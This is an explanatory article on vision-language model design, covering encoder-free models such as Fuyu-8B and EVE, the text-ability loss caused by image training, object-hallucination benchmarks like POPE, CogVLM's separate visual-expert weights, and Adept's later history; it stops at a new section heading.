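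A model without an image encoder can learn to follow instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models in which only the 12-billion-parameter model lacks an image encoder. All of them went through instruction tuning. On IFEval, which measures whether answers obey instructions in the prompt, that model scored 97.2, compared with 96.7 for the next smaller model and 98.5 for the next larger one.

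Architecture still has an indirect effect, because it determines how much a language model has to change to use images. EVE, an encoder-free model, had to learn to process images within its language model. According to *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (2024), long training on only image-text data weakened EVE's language ability and instruction following.

### How learning to see can weaken text ability

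In LLaVA and EVE, the weights that process images also process text, so training them on short web captions can overwrite what they learned from books, articles and code. Wang and colleagues showed this by training a language model directly on image-caption pairs. After 2,500 steps, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen to 24.9, about the 25 expected from random guessing. CogVLM avoids the problem by freezing the original language weights and training separate ones for visual tokens.

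The usual alternative is to keep text-only data in the training mix. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, for example, includes text-only conversations. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of different proportions of text-only data on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with an image encoder, trained from scratch using the same total compute each time.

| Text-only to image-text data | Average on text tests | MMLU | Average on visual questions |
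|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 50.1 | 36.2 | 28.0 (blank images) |
| 90:10 | 49.3 | 36.3 | 41.2 |
| 70:30 | 48.0 | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| 50:50 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

With 90% text in the training data, the model kept its MMLU score and gained most of the available visual ability. Reducing text to 70% raised the score on visual questions by another 2.2 points but lowered MMLU by 4.6. These models had no earlier text training, so the experiment measures how much text ability is lost when images replace text in training, rather than the damage to a finished language model. The loss depends little on the encoder, since encoder-based and encoder-free models had similar text scores in Brown and colleagues' main comparisons.

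Gemma 4 12B, an encoder-free model that Google DeepMind trained from scratch on text, code, images and audio, scored 77.2 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The next smaller Gemma 4 model scored 69.4, and the next larger one scored 82.6. Gemma 4 12B evidently kept strong text ability, but without a text-only version for comparison, it's unclear how much, if at all, training on images lowered its score.

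### Measuring objects that are not there

A fluent answer may describe things that the image doesn't contain. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define object hallucination as producing descriptions with objects that are inconsistent with the image or absent from it. An older measure, CHAIR, counts such objects in captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

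The hallucination rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the rate was 62.7%, partly because the answers were longer.

They therefore proposed POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their main test uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The random version of the test picks the absent objects at random, the popular version uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

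| Absent objects | LLaVA: accuracy | LLaVA: "yes" answers | InstructBLIP: accuracy | InstructBLIP: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.4% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 55.2% |
| Popular | 52.4% | 97.4% | 81.4% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | 50.8% | 99.1% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

The original LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question in POPE. Its F1 score, the main measure Li and colleagues use, was 67.0 on the adversarial version of the test. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms), and a program that always answers "yes" gets 66.7. A POPE score is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of "yes" answers.

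Models can also make the opposite mistake and deny that an object is present when it is. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a precision of 99.7% on the random version but an accuracy of only 84.1%. These figures imply that it almost never confirmed an absent object but denied about a third of the objects that were there.

Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, since LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about the same however the question is worded. Their comparison with captions is more convincing, because none of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its captions. But POPE needs only a one-word answer, as *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026)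 points out, so it can't directly measure errors that build up over a long description.

### Language habits and other causes

Language models learn which words tend to occur together. Texts about dining tables often mention chairs, so "chair" is a likely word even when the picture has none. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that on average 46% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 object types. In images with a dining table, 56% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Instruction data written by text-only GPT-4 may strengthen this tendency, since GPT-4 could add plausible details that the image didn't support.

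*NoLan* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested the CLIP encoder separately on POPE questions where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, and found that CLIP could usually tell whether the object was present. LLaVA's predictions with and without the image were also closer together when it hallucinated than when it didn't. In these cases, the information seems to have reached the language model but had too little influence on the answer.

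The image encoder can also cause hallucination. *SDCD* (2026) links hallucination to encoders that rely on local texture when they lack reliable information about an object's overall structure. Liu and colleagues had noticed a similar error in LLaVA, which reported strawberry-flavoured yoghurt in a refrigerator that contained only yoghurt and strawberries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* that different encoders produce different patterns of hallucination.

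### What reduces hallucination

Some methods leave the model unchanged and adjust its predictions as it writes. *NoLan* suppresses the influence of language habits in this way. A common form of the adjustment is

$$\ell(x)=\ell_{\text{image}}(x)+\alpha\left(\ell_{\text{image}}(x)-\ell_{\text{text}}(x)\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{image}}(x)$ and $\ell_{\text{text}}(x)$ are the model's scores for the next token $x$ with and without the image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose "chair" scores 3 in both cases, while "bench" scores 2.5 with the image and 1 without it. With $\alpha=1$, "chair" stays at 3 and "bench" rises to 4, so the model writes "bench". The price is a second prediction for every token.

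Such methods add little to newer models. In *When Images Speak Louder* (2025), two older methods lowered InternVL-2.5's POPE score, and the paper's own method raised it only from 89.0 to 89.3. The method in *Revisit What You See* raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on POPE's random version from 94.53% to 94.57%.

Changes to training look more promising. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on images altered to break up the usual combinations of objects improved LLaVA-1.5's POPE results, especially on the adversarial version. But the choice of data matters. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on descriptions of particular objects in images lowered POPE accuracy, while adding a loss on individual patches raised it. Google DeepMind included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 4's tuning data,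 and reports better factuality with no decline in other areas.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, used a stricter test than POPE. They edited photographs so that the right answer to a question changed, and gave credit only if the model answered correctly for both the original and the edited version. On pairs where the edit added or removed an object that usually goes with the scene, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.9% and its successor, LLaVA-1.6, scored 61.0%. LLaVA-1.6 has both higher input resolution and better instruction data, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Raising the resolution of LLaVA-1.5's encoder from 224 to 336 pixels added only 1.2 points, and using a 13-billion-parameter language model in LLaVA-1.6 added 1.5. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 scored almost the same, at 85.9 and 86.4.

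### Does an image encoder make a difference?

No controlled study appears to have compared encoder-based and encoder-free models on object hallucination. Brown and colleagues' benchmarks have no separate category for it, and the open models that He and colleagues tested all have encoders. The available POPE scores come from models that also differ in data, size and training.

| Model | How images enter | POPE score |
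|---|---|---|
| InternVL-1.5, 2.2B | Image encoder | 88.3 |
| CogVLM-Chat | Image encoder, plus vision-only weights | 87.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Image encoder | 85.9 |
| Emu3, 8B | Discrete image codes | 85.2 |
| EVE, 7B | Encoder-free | 85.0 |
| Fuyu-8B | Encoder-free | 74.1 |

EVE scores within a point of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, so a model can do about as well on that benchmark without an image encoder. Fuyu's low score may be due as much to its lack of instruction tuning as to its architecture.

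## What do CogVLM's separate weights for image tokens add?

A developer who joins an image encoder to a language model can freeze the language model or train it. Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), designed CogVLM in 2023 to avoid a drawback they saw in each option.

### Why neither freezing nor training was enough

A frozen language model processes visual tokens with weights trained only on text. A connector can fit the visual tokens to the first layer, but Wang and colleagues argue that the tokens may drift, layer by layer, away from the inputs the deeper layers were trained on. They also point out that captions have a typical style and length. If only the connector is trained, it has to encode that style and length in the visual tokens, along with the content of the image.

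Wang and colleagues liken visual tokens in a frozen language model to P-tuning, which adapts a model to a new text task by adding learned vectors to the input and leaving the model's weights alone. They regard LoRA, which instead makes a small change to the weights in every layer, as the better and more stable method. The comparison is a reason to change the layers, but it isn't a reason to give images their own weights.

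CogVLM uses separate weights for image tokens to prevent the kind of forgetting seen in Wang and colleagues' MMLU test. They also cite Google's PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots, whose 8-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its text-generation performance when Google trained the language weights on multimodal data.

### How the visual expert works

CogVLM keeps the original language weights for text and adds a second set, the visual expert, for visual tokens. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer, and let $m(i)$ be $I$ if the position holds a visual token and $T$ if it holds text. The layer computes

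$$q_i=W^Q_{m(i)}\,x_i,\qquad k_i=W^K_{m(i)}\,x_i,\qquad v_i=W^V_{m(i)}\,x_i$$

The matrices marked $T$ are Vicuna's, and those marked $I$ belong to the visual expert. All positions then take part in a single attention step, as in any decoder with a causal mask.

The feed-forward step also uses separate weights for visual and text tokens. If $x'_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after attention, the layer computes $\text{FFN}_I(x'_i)$ for a visual token and $\text{FFN}_T(x'_i)$ for a text token.

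Suppose a 224-pixel photograph gives 256 visual tokens and is followed by a ten-token question. In every layer, the visual expert computes queries, keys and values for the 256 visual tokens, and Vicuna's weights do the same for the ten text tokens. Attention then compares the query of the question's last token with all 266 keys and takes a weighted average of the 266 values.

For this to work, the visual expert must produce keys that text queries can match. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and Wang and colleagues suggest that each head captures a particular aspect of meaning. The visual expert can learn to transform the image features to suit each head. Its weights start as a copy of Vicuna's, so its keys and values are compatible with the text queries from the beginning.

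CogVLM also, unusually, gives all visual tokens the same position number. Vicuna encodes word order in the queries and keys in a way that tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. With ordinary numbering, attention from a question after the image would favour the nearest visual tokens, which come from the bottom of the picture. CogVLM can use a single number because the image encoder has already recorded where each patch belongs. A model that receives bare patches would need another way to represent their locations.

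### Why text-only inputs give the same output

If the input contains no image, every position has $m(i)=T$ and CogVLM never uses the visual expert. As long as Vicuna's weights stay frozen, the output is therefore exactly the same as Vicuna's, whatever the visual expert has learned. Text before an image is also unaffected because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the visual tokens. Text after an image does attend to them, so it is affected.

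This guarantee applies to the pretrained base model. For the chat model, an earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues describes instruction tuning that updated everything except the image encoder, with a tenth of the usual learning rate for the language model. The version published in 2024 gives the reduced rate to the image encoder instead. If tuning changed Vicuna's weights at all, the chat model's answers to text-only questions are no longer guaranteed to match Vicuna's.

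### Where the 17 billion parameters are

CogVLM-17B contains a 7-billion-parameter language model. Most of the rest is in the visual expert and the image encoder.

| Part | Parameters | What it processes |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (EVA2-CLIP-E) | 4.4 billion | Patches |
| Connector | 0.14 billion | Encoder outputs |
| Visual expert | About 6.5 billion | Visual tokens in every layer |
| Language model (Vicuna-7B) | About 6.7 billion | Text tokens in every layer |

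About 4.3 billion of the visual expert's parameters are in the feed-forward networks, and the rest are in attention. The visual expert is slightly smaller than Vicuna because it doesn't copy the word embeddings or the matrix that predicts the next word. CogVLM's parts add up to nearly 18 billion parameters, although its model card on Hugging Face lists 10 billion for vision and 7 billion for language.

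The visual expert adds almost no computation per token, because each token passes through only one of the two sets of weights. The number of operations is the same as if Vicuna processed the whole sequence alone. When CogVLM generates its answer, each new token is text and uses only Vicuna's weights.

The main drawback is memory, because both sets of weights have to be available. At two bytes per parameter, CogVLM's weights take up about 35 gigabytes, compared with about 13 for Vicuna alone. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, CogVLM needs nearly 40 gigabytes of GPU memory to run. The visual expert also grows with the language model. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, each needing about 0.2 billion extra parameters, and a language model of 100 billion parameters would need roughly 100 billion more.

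Wang and colleagues tested smaller versions of the visual expert. Placing it in only every fourth layer cuts the trainable parameters, including the connector's, from 6.6 billion to 1.7 billion. Keeping it in every layer but only in the feed-forward networks cuts them to 4.4 billion.

### How Wang and colleagues trained it

In the first pretraining stage, CogVLM learned to predict captions using a collection of 1.5 billion image-text pairs. This stage ran for 120,000 steps with 8,192 pairs each, or about 980 million pairs.

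The second stage mixed captioning with questions about where objects are. CogVLM answers these questions in text, giving the edges of a box as four numbers from 000 to 999. To create the training data, Wang and colleagues used one program to extract nouns from captions and another to draw a box around each object, which produced 40 million images. The stage ran for 60,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. Halfway through, they raised the input size from 224 to 490 pixels, which increased the number of visual tokens from 256 to 1,225.

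Pretraining updated only the connector and the visual expert. This took about 4,096 A100 GPU-days, or 98,000 GPU-hours, more than 470 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's entire training took. Training takes a lot of compute even with Vicuna frozen, because the visual expert has nearly as many weights to update as Vicuna itself.

### What happens without the visual expert

Wang and colleagues used five tests to compare several versions of CogVLM after 6,000 training steps. COCO and NoCaps test captioning, and NoCaps includes many objects that COCO lacks. Both are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The other three test question answering: VQAv2 about everyday photographs, OKVQA about matters that need outside knowledge, and TextVQA about text in the picture.

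| Parts trained | Trainable parameters | COCO | NoCaps | OKVQA | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector only | 0.14 billion | 131.2 | 111.5 | 55.1 | 40.7 | 73.8 |
| Connector and language model, no visual expert | 6.9 billion | 140.3 | 118.5 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Connector and visual expert in every fourth layer | 1.7 billion | 138.7 | 117.4 | 58.9 | 44.1 | 77.6 |
| Connector and feed-forward visual expert only | 4.4 billion | 140.0 | 118.7 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 78.6 |
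| Connector and full visual expert | 6.6 billion | 142.8 | 120.1 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 80.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from training weights inside the language model, whether or not they are separate. On VQAv2, training Vicuna itself raised the score by 5.1 points over training the connector alone, and using the full visual expert instead added another 1.1 points.

Of the three question-answering tests, separate weights helped most on OKVQA, where the gain over training Vicuna was 2.5 points. Even the version with a visual expert in every fourth layer beat the trained Vicuna there, although it did worse on VQAv2. This fits the idea that training on captions erodes knowledge the model learned from text. The evidence is limited because the runs were a twentieth as long as the first pretraining stage, and the paper gives one score per version, with no measure of chance variation. A longer run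 could close the gap, or widen it if forgetting continues.

When Wang and colleagues started the visual expert from random weights instead of Vicuna's, the OKVQA score fell by 3.4 points and the VQAv2 score by 0.9. Weights trained only on text are evidently a useful starting point for processing visual tokens, at least those that have already passed through an image encoder. A bidirectional mask among visual tokens lowered all five scores slightly. Wang and colleagues had not expected this but suspect that a causal mask fits better with what the language model has already learned.

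The CogVLM paper also tests a version with a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder instead of the 4.4-billion-parameter one. The VQAv2 score fell by one point and TextVQA by 2.5, while NoCaps rose by 2.4. Much of the large encoder's capacity therefore seems unnecessary outside text reading. But CogVLM never ran without an encoder, so the experiment can't show whether vision-only weights could replace one. Later models such as EVEv2 and Mono-InternVL use vision-only weights without an encoder, and Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 where such weights work best.

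### How CogVLM scored in its time

In late 2023, CogVLM was among the strongest open-weight vision-language models. After separate fine-tuning for each benchmark, it scored 84.7 on VQAv2, close to the 86.1 of Google's 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X. On VizWiz, which uses photographs and questions from blind people, it scored 75.8 and PaLI-X scored 70.9. A version tuned to locate objects scored 92.8% on RefCOCO, where the model must find the object a phrase describes. The best specialised system in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 92.6%.

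The chat version did much better than LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu. The table also includes MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images.

| Model | VQAv2 | MM-Vet | MMBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-Chat | 82.3 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 41.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 80.0 | 35.4 | 67.7 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 78.5 | 30.5 | 64.3 | – |
| Fuyu-8B | 74.2 | – | – | 27.4 |

Wang and colleagues take the low scores of InstructBLIP, which keeps its language model frozen, as evidence that a model needs to combine vision and language in its deeper layers. LLaVA-1.5 complicates this argument because its developers trained the language model but added no visual expert, and it beats InstructBLIP by 30 points on MMBench.

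The design also works with other language models. When LLaMA3-8B replaced Vicuna-7B, the score on MMBench rose from 77.6 to 80.5, and the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 34.5 to 38.1. With GLM3-32B, the scores were 82.3 and 45.1.

### What the same group built next

In its earlier model, VisualGLM, the group had trained only a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. After CogVLM, the group kept the visual expert for two more models. In *CogAgent*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted CogVLM to operate computers and phones from screenshots, and added a separate branch for high-resolution images. They trained only this branch, which has 646 million parameters, for the first 20,000 steps of pretraining, then trained the visual expert as well for the next 40,000. They updated every parameter in the final fine-tuning, so text-only behaviour was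 no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

CogVLM2, released in 2024, also has a visual expert. By then its developers were exploring a different approach, which trains models on vision and language data together to make them natively multimodal.

The later GLM models use that approach without a visual expert. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes two open-weight models that combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model, as in LLaVA. Their developers included plain text in the pretraining data to preserve language ability. The main pretraining stage covered up to 1.5 trillion tokens of text and images. VentureBeat reports that GLM-4.6V has the same three parts.

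The description of the GLM-4.5V architecture doesn't mention the visual expert or explain its absence. Size is one possible reason, because GLM-4.5V has 106 billion parameters, of which each token uses 12 billion, and a second set of weights for images would add nearly 100 billion. But GLM-4.1V-Thinking has only 9 billion parameters and also lacks a visual expert, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mixed training also makes the visual expert less necessary, because a model that continues to train on text is less likely to lose its language ability.

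*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) continues in this direction, combining vision and language from pretraining onwards. The model matches the coding ability of its text-only base model, GLM-5-Turbo, and beats it on three coding tests. This is good evidence that a model can keep its text skills without frozen weights, although it covers only coding and agent tasks. The developers also found that skills sometimes declined when they were left out of the later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

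GLM-5V-Turbo's developers also encountered the mismatch between visual and text vectors that motivated CogVLM. Their model has a small extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this module learned better when they replaced every visual token in its input with the same placeholder. They suspect the module is too small to handle vectors distributed so differently from those of text. The main language model still receives the real visual tokens and processes them with the same weights it uses for text.

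Some developers still freeze the language model. *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, on Hugging Face, is an unofficial addition to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 744 billion parameters. Its developer took the image encoder from Kimi-K2.6 and trained only a connector of 49.5 million parameters. This leaves the text model unchanged, as CogVLM's pretraining did, but doesn't add a second set of weights to every layer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training only the connector gave the lowest scores on all five tests, but they used a language model about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2.

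## How does Fuyu work without an image encoder?

LLaVA and CogVLM both pass an image through a trained vision network before the language model receives it. Fuyu-8B, which the startup Adept released on 17 October 2023, has no such network. It uses a single matrix multiplication to turn pixels into input for its decoder. The decoder has the same architecture as Persimmon-8B, a text-only language model that Adept had released about a month earlier.

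### One image, step by step

Suppose a user submits a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 pixels high. Fuyu-8B's configuration file, as hosted on Hugging Face, sets the patch size at 30 pixels, so the program cuts the photograph into 16 rows of 22 patches, or 352 in all. The program pads the last patch in each row because 640 isn't a multiple of 30. Each patch has 30 × 30 pixels with three colour values apiece, which the program flattens into a list of 2,700 numbers.

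A single linear layer turns the list for patch $i$, written $p_i$, into a visual token:

$$h_i=W p_i+b,\qquad p_i\in\mathbb{R}^{2700},\quad W\in\mathbb{R}^{4096\times 2700},\quad h_i\in\mathbb{R}^{4096}$$

The output is the same length as a word embedding, and $b$ is a learned offset. Image patches go through this layer instead of the table lookup used for text tokens.

In the code of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the sequence starts with the 22 visual tokens of the image's top row and an image-newline token. The remaining rows follow from top to bottom, each ending with the same newline token, which is an ordinary vocabulary entry with its own embedding. The photograph's 352 visual tokens and 16 newline tokens take up 368 positions. They are followed by a token that opens the text, the user's question, and a token that marks the beginning of the answer. Fuyu's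 36 layers process this sequence with causal attention and generate the answer one token at a time. In one of Adept's examples, Fuyu is asked the colour of a bus in a picture and answers that it is blue.

The newline tokens indicate the picture's shape. Fuyu numbers its positions in a single line, as for text, so without these tokens 352 patches could equally form 22 rows of 16 or 11 rows of 32. The patch directly below another one comes 23 positions later in the 640-pixel photograph, but 65 positions later in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Fuyu has to learn to infer this distance from the newline tokens.

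Because of Fuyu's causal mask, the vector for the top-left patch contains nothing about the rest of the picture, even after 36 layers. The model can relate the top of the picture to the bottom only in the vectors for later patches and the text. In LLaVA, by contrast, every patch attends to every other patch inside CLIP before Vicuna starts.

Pretrained encoders such as CLIP process the image without access to the question. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), by researchers at Hugging Face, mentions this drawback. A decoder that takes in raw patches could avoid it if the question came before the image. But Fuyu's released format puts the image first, so its visual tokens don't depend on the question either.

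### Eleven million weights

The projection matrix $W$ has about 11 million weights (2,700 × 4,096). ViT-Large, the type of encoder in LLaVA, has about 300 million, and CogVLM's encoder has 4.4 billion. *HEMM* (2024), an evaluation of multimodal models, lists Fuyu's language model, Persimmon-8B, at 9.3 billion parameters, so the projection is roughly a thousandth of Fuyu.

An image encoder uses extra weights to relate the patches to one another. Fuyu has no encoder, so its decoder has to relate them using the same weights it uses for text.

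$W$ maps 2,700 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so it can preserve every pixel value, and the same would be true for patches of up to 36 pixels a side. Training doesn't guarantee that the learned matrix will do so, and the information it preserves is useful only if the decoder learns to interpret it.

### Adept's reasons for the design

Adept argued that leaving out the encoder simplified training, allowed images of any size, made the model fast and suited it to agents that work with screens and documents. Some of these advantages depend on the design more than others.

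Removing the image encoder simplifies training. Rodriguez (2023), in *Meet Fuyu-8B*, summarises the complications that Adept wanted to avoid. Developers of encoder-based models usually train the encoder separately, decide when to freeze each component, and sometimes add a stage for high-resolution images. To build a larger model, they also have to decide how to divide the extra parameters between the encoder and the decoder. Fuyu has only a decoder, so Adept avoided most of these decisions and could train on images of all sizes in one stage.

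But the decoder then has to learn everything about images during that stage. Liu and colleagues could train LLaVA-1.5 cheaply because others had already trained CLIP and Vicuna. A Fuyu-style model can't reuse a trained vision network, so the design makes more sense for a company that trains its own models at scale than for a small research group.

The design also lets Fuyu accept images of any size, within limits. In 2023, many encoders accepted only a fixed size, so developers had to shrink, pad or distort other images. Fuyu can take a longer sequence instead. However, Adept set a target size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in the model's preprocessing file, and the program shrinks anything larger to fit. These limits suit a landscape computer screen, which gives 2,304 patches. A phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels shrinks to 486 by 1,080, which could make small text hard to read. How well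 Fuyu understands an unusual size or shape must also depend on whether its training data included similar images. The encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also accepts images of varying size, so this advantage is not exclusive to encoder-free models.

The argument that omitting the encoder makes Fuyu faster is weaker. Analytics India Magazine's *Adept Releases Fuyu-8B for Multimodal AI Agents* repeats the company's claim that Fuyu responds to large images in under 100 milliseconds, which would depend heavily on the hardware and the length of the answer. Omitting the encoder saves little computation by itself, because a 300-million-parameter encoder adds only about 4% to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter decoder for the same number of visual tokens. Fuyu's large patches probably matter more. Each covers 4.6 times the area of a 14-pixel CLIP patch, so the same picture produces far fewer tokens.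 An encoder-based model can get a similar reduction by merging blocks of four patches before they enter the language model.

Adept designed Fuyu mainly to serve its own product, and described the model as designed "from the ground up for digital agents" (quoted in Clark, 2023, *Import AI 345*). Much business software has no complete programming interface, so an agent has to find the right buttons and menus on the screen, and the information it needs is often in charts, slides or PDFs. The architecture helps by letting the model take in a whole screen in its original proportions, but recognising a menu or reading a label depends on training data. Adept had trained its internal models to read the text inside a given box and to draw a box around a given piece of text.

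The released weights seem to have some of these skills. In *Released capabilities*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a contributor posted code that prompts Fuyu-8B with a special instruction and a set of coordinates. The model should return the name printed there. The contributor expected the reverse task, finding the coordinates of a given name, to work as well. Neither task requires an encoder-free design. CogVLM learned to locate objects and CogAgent learned to operate computers from screenshots, and both use image encoders.

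### Scores and Adept's criticism of the tests

Adept published results on four benchmarks for Fuyu-8B and a larger model, Fuyu-Medium, which it kept private. The COCO column gives CIDEr scores for captions, and AI2D tests how well a model understands diagrams.

| Model | VQAv2 | OKVQA | COCO captions | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | 74.2 | 60.6 | 141 | 64.5 |
| Fuyu-Medium | 77.4 | 63.1 | 138 | 73.7 |
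| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 80.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen-VL, 10B | 79.5 | 58.6 | – | 62.3 |
| PaLM-E, 12B | 76.2 | 55.5 | 135 | – |
| PaLM-E, 562B | 80.0 | 66.1 | 138 | – |
| PaLI-X, 55B | 86.1 | 66.1 | 149 | 81.2 |

Fuyu-8B beat Qwen-VL, an encoder-based model of similar size from Alibaba, on OKVQA and AI2D but trailed it by 5.3 points on VQAv2. It also beat the smaller PaLM-E on two of three tests. PaLI-X did best overall, but its developers had fine-tuned it separately for each task, according to Analytics India Magazine.

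Adept argued that the tests were poor measures of ability. Data Phoenix's *Adept is open sourcing its small multimodal model Fuyu-8B* recounts two of Adept's examples. One OKVQA image showed a bear playing a snare drum, and Fuyu got no credit for answering "snare" because the expected answer was "drum". Fuyu's caption for a picture of Big Ben at night lost points for naming the landmark because none of the reference captions named it. Fuyu-Medium scored lower than Fuyu-8B on COCO but higher on the other three tests, which gives Adept's criticism some support.

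But such flaws penalise every model that gives precise answers, so they don't explain why Fuyu trailed LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2. A more likely cause is that LLaVA-1.5 had trained on VQAv2 questions and so had practised the expected style of answer. Its score on GQA rose sharply after it trained on that benchmark's questions, which shows how much such practice can help. Fuyu may have had some practice too. Hugging Face's *Fuyu* documentation repeats Adept's advice to request captions with the words "Generate a coco-style caption", which suggests that the training data included COCO-style captions. If so, Fuyu was not new to the task when it scored 141.

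Other researchers rated Fuyu less favorably than Adept's table might suggest. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* says that Fuyu scored significantly lower than the best models of similar size from around the same time. Fuyu's lack of instruction tuning probably explains part of the gap.

### What outsiders could and could not check

Anyone can download and test Fuyu-8B, but its CC BY-NC 4.0 licence forbids commercial use. Adept had released Persimmon-8B under the more permissive Apache licence. Adept described Fuyu-8B as a raw model for research, with no instruction tuning and no safeguards against undesirable outputs.

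Adept released Fuyu's weights but not its training data or the proportions of text and images in that data. *PaliGemma* (2024) points out that Adept also published no ablations, meaning versions of the model with one component changed or removed. Without this information, a weak score could be due to the missing image encoder, the data or too little training.

The PaliGemma paper tries to fill this gap by removing the SigLIP encoder from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, and feeding raw patches to the decoder. The version without an encoder went through the same main pretraining and fine-tuning on individual tasks, with a learning rate adjusted for the new set-up. It still did significantly worse than the original, but it improved with longer pretraining, which the paper calls potentially promising.

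SigLIP had trained on 40 billion image-text pairs before it became part of PaliGemma, while the encoder-free version trained on at most one billion. The experiment therefore can't show which design would perform better with equal visual training. It does show a practical problem with Fuyu's design in 2024, when developers could download an encoder that was already trained, and a model without one had to make up for the missing training.

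*Building and better understanding vision-language models* warns that handling images inside the language model might weaken its performance on text, and notes that few vision-language models had been tested on text alone.

### What became of Fuyu and Adept

Fuyu-Heavy, a larger model that Adept announced in January 2024 for its enterprise product, offers some evidence on both questions. Adept (2024) reports that it scored 48.3 on MMMU, the test of university-level questions with images, compared with 47.9 for Google's Gemini Pro and 59.4 for Gemini Ultra. Fuyu-8B had scored 27.4. On text, Fuyu-Heavy beat Gemini Pro on MMLU by 72.1 to 71.8, but trailed it by up to 9.7 points on the other three tests that Adept lists.

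When Adept scaled the design up to build Fuyu-Heavy, it found good image data scarce and had to develop ways to balance text and image tasks. It also changed the architecture and training procedure "substantially" to keep training stable, but gave no details. Fuyu-Heavy's scores show that a descendant of Fuyu could compete with leading models, but because of these changes, they don't show how well the original design would have scaled. Adept kept Fuyu-Heavy's weights private.

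Adept soon stopped competing to develop such models. On 28 June 2024, it announced that its chief executive, David Luan, and several other co-founders were leaving for Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reports that the startup had raised over $410 million. According to Newsio's *Amazon beefs up AI development hiring execs from startup Adept* (2024), Adept said that developing its own models would have required still more capital and that it would concentrate on agents.

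Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye and Erich Elsen, who had all worked on Fuyu-8B, joined Amazon, according to an internal Amazon memo in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Amazon also licensed Adept's multimodal models and some of its datasets. The Office of Senator Wyden's *Letter to FTC DOJ on AI competition* cites a report that close to 66% of Adept's employees went to Amazon, and urges US competition authorities to investigate the deal.

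NVIDIA's *fuyu-8b* page now marks its hosted version of the model as deprecated. Researchers have continued to use the weights, and *Believing Is Seeing*, from November 2026, includes Fuyu-8B in its experiments as a model without an image encoder. Adept's secrecy about training gave other developers a reason to work out their own method. The first prominent result was EVE. Its developers used publicly available data, and their paper, *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models*, reports better performance than Fuyu-8B.

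## How have encoder-free models been trained since Fuyu?

A language model is slow to learn from raw image patches, and the long training can damage its ability with text. Several developers who followed Adept started with a pretrained language model and transferred visual knowledge to it from an existing encoder. Google DeepMind instead trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch.

### Copying an encoder during training

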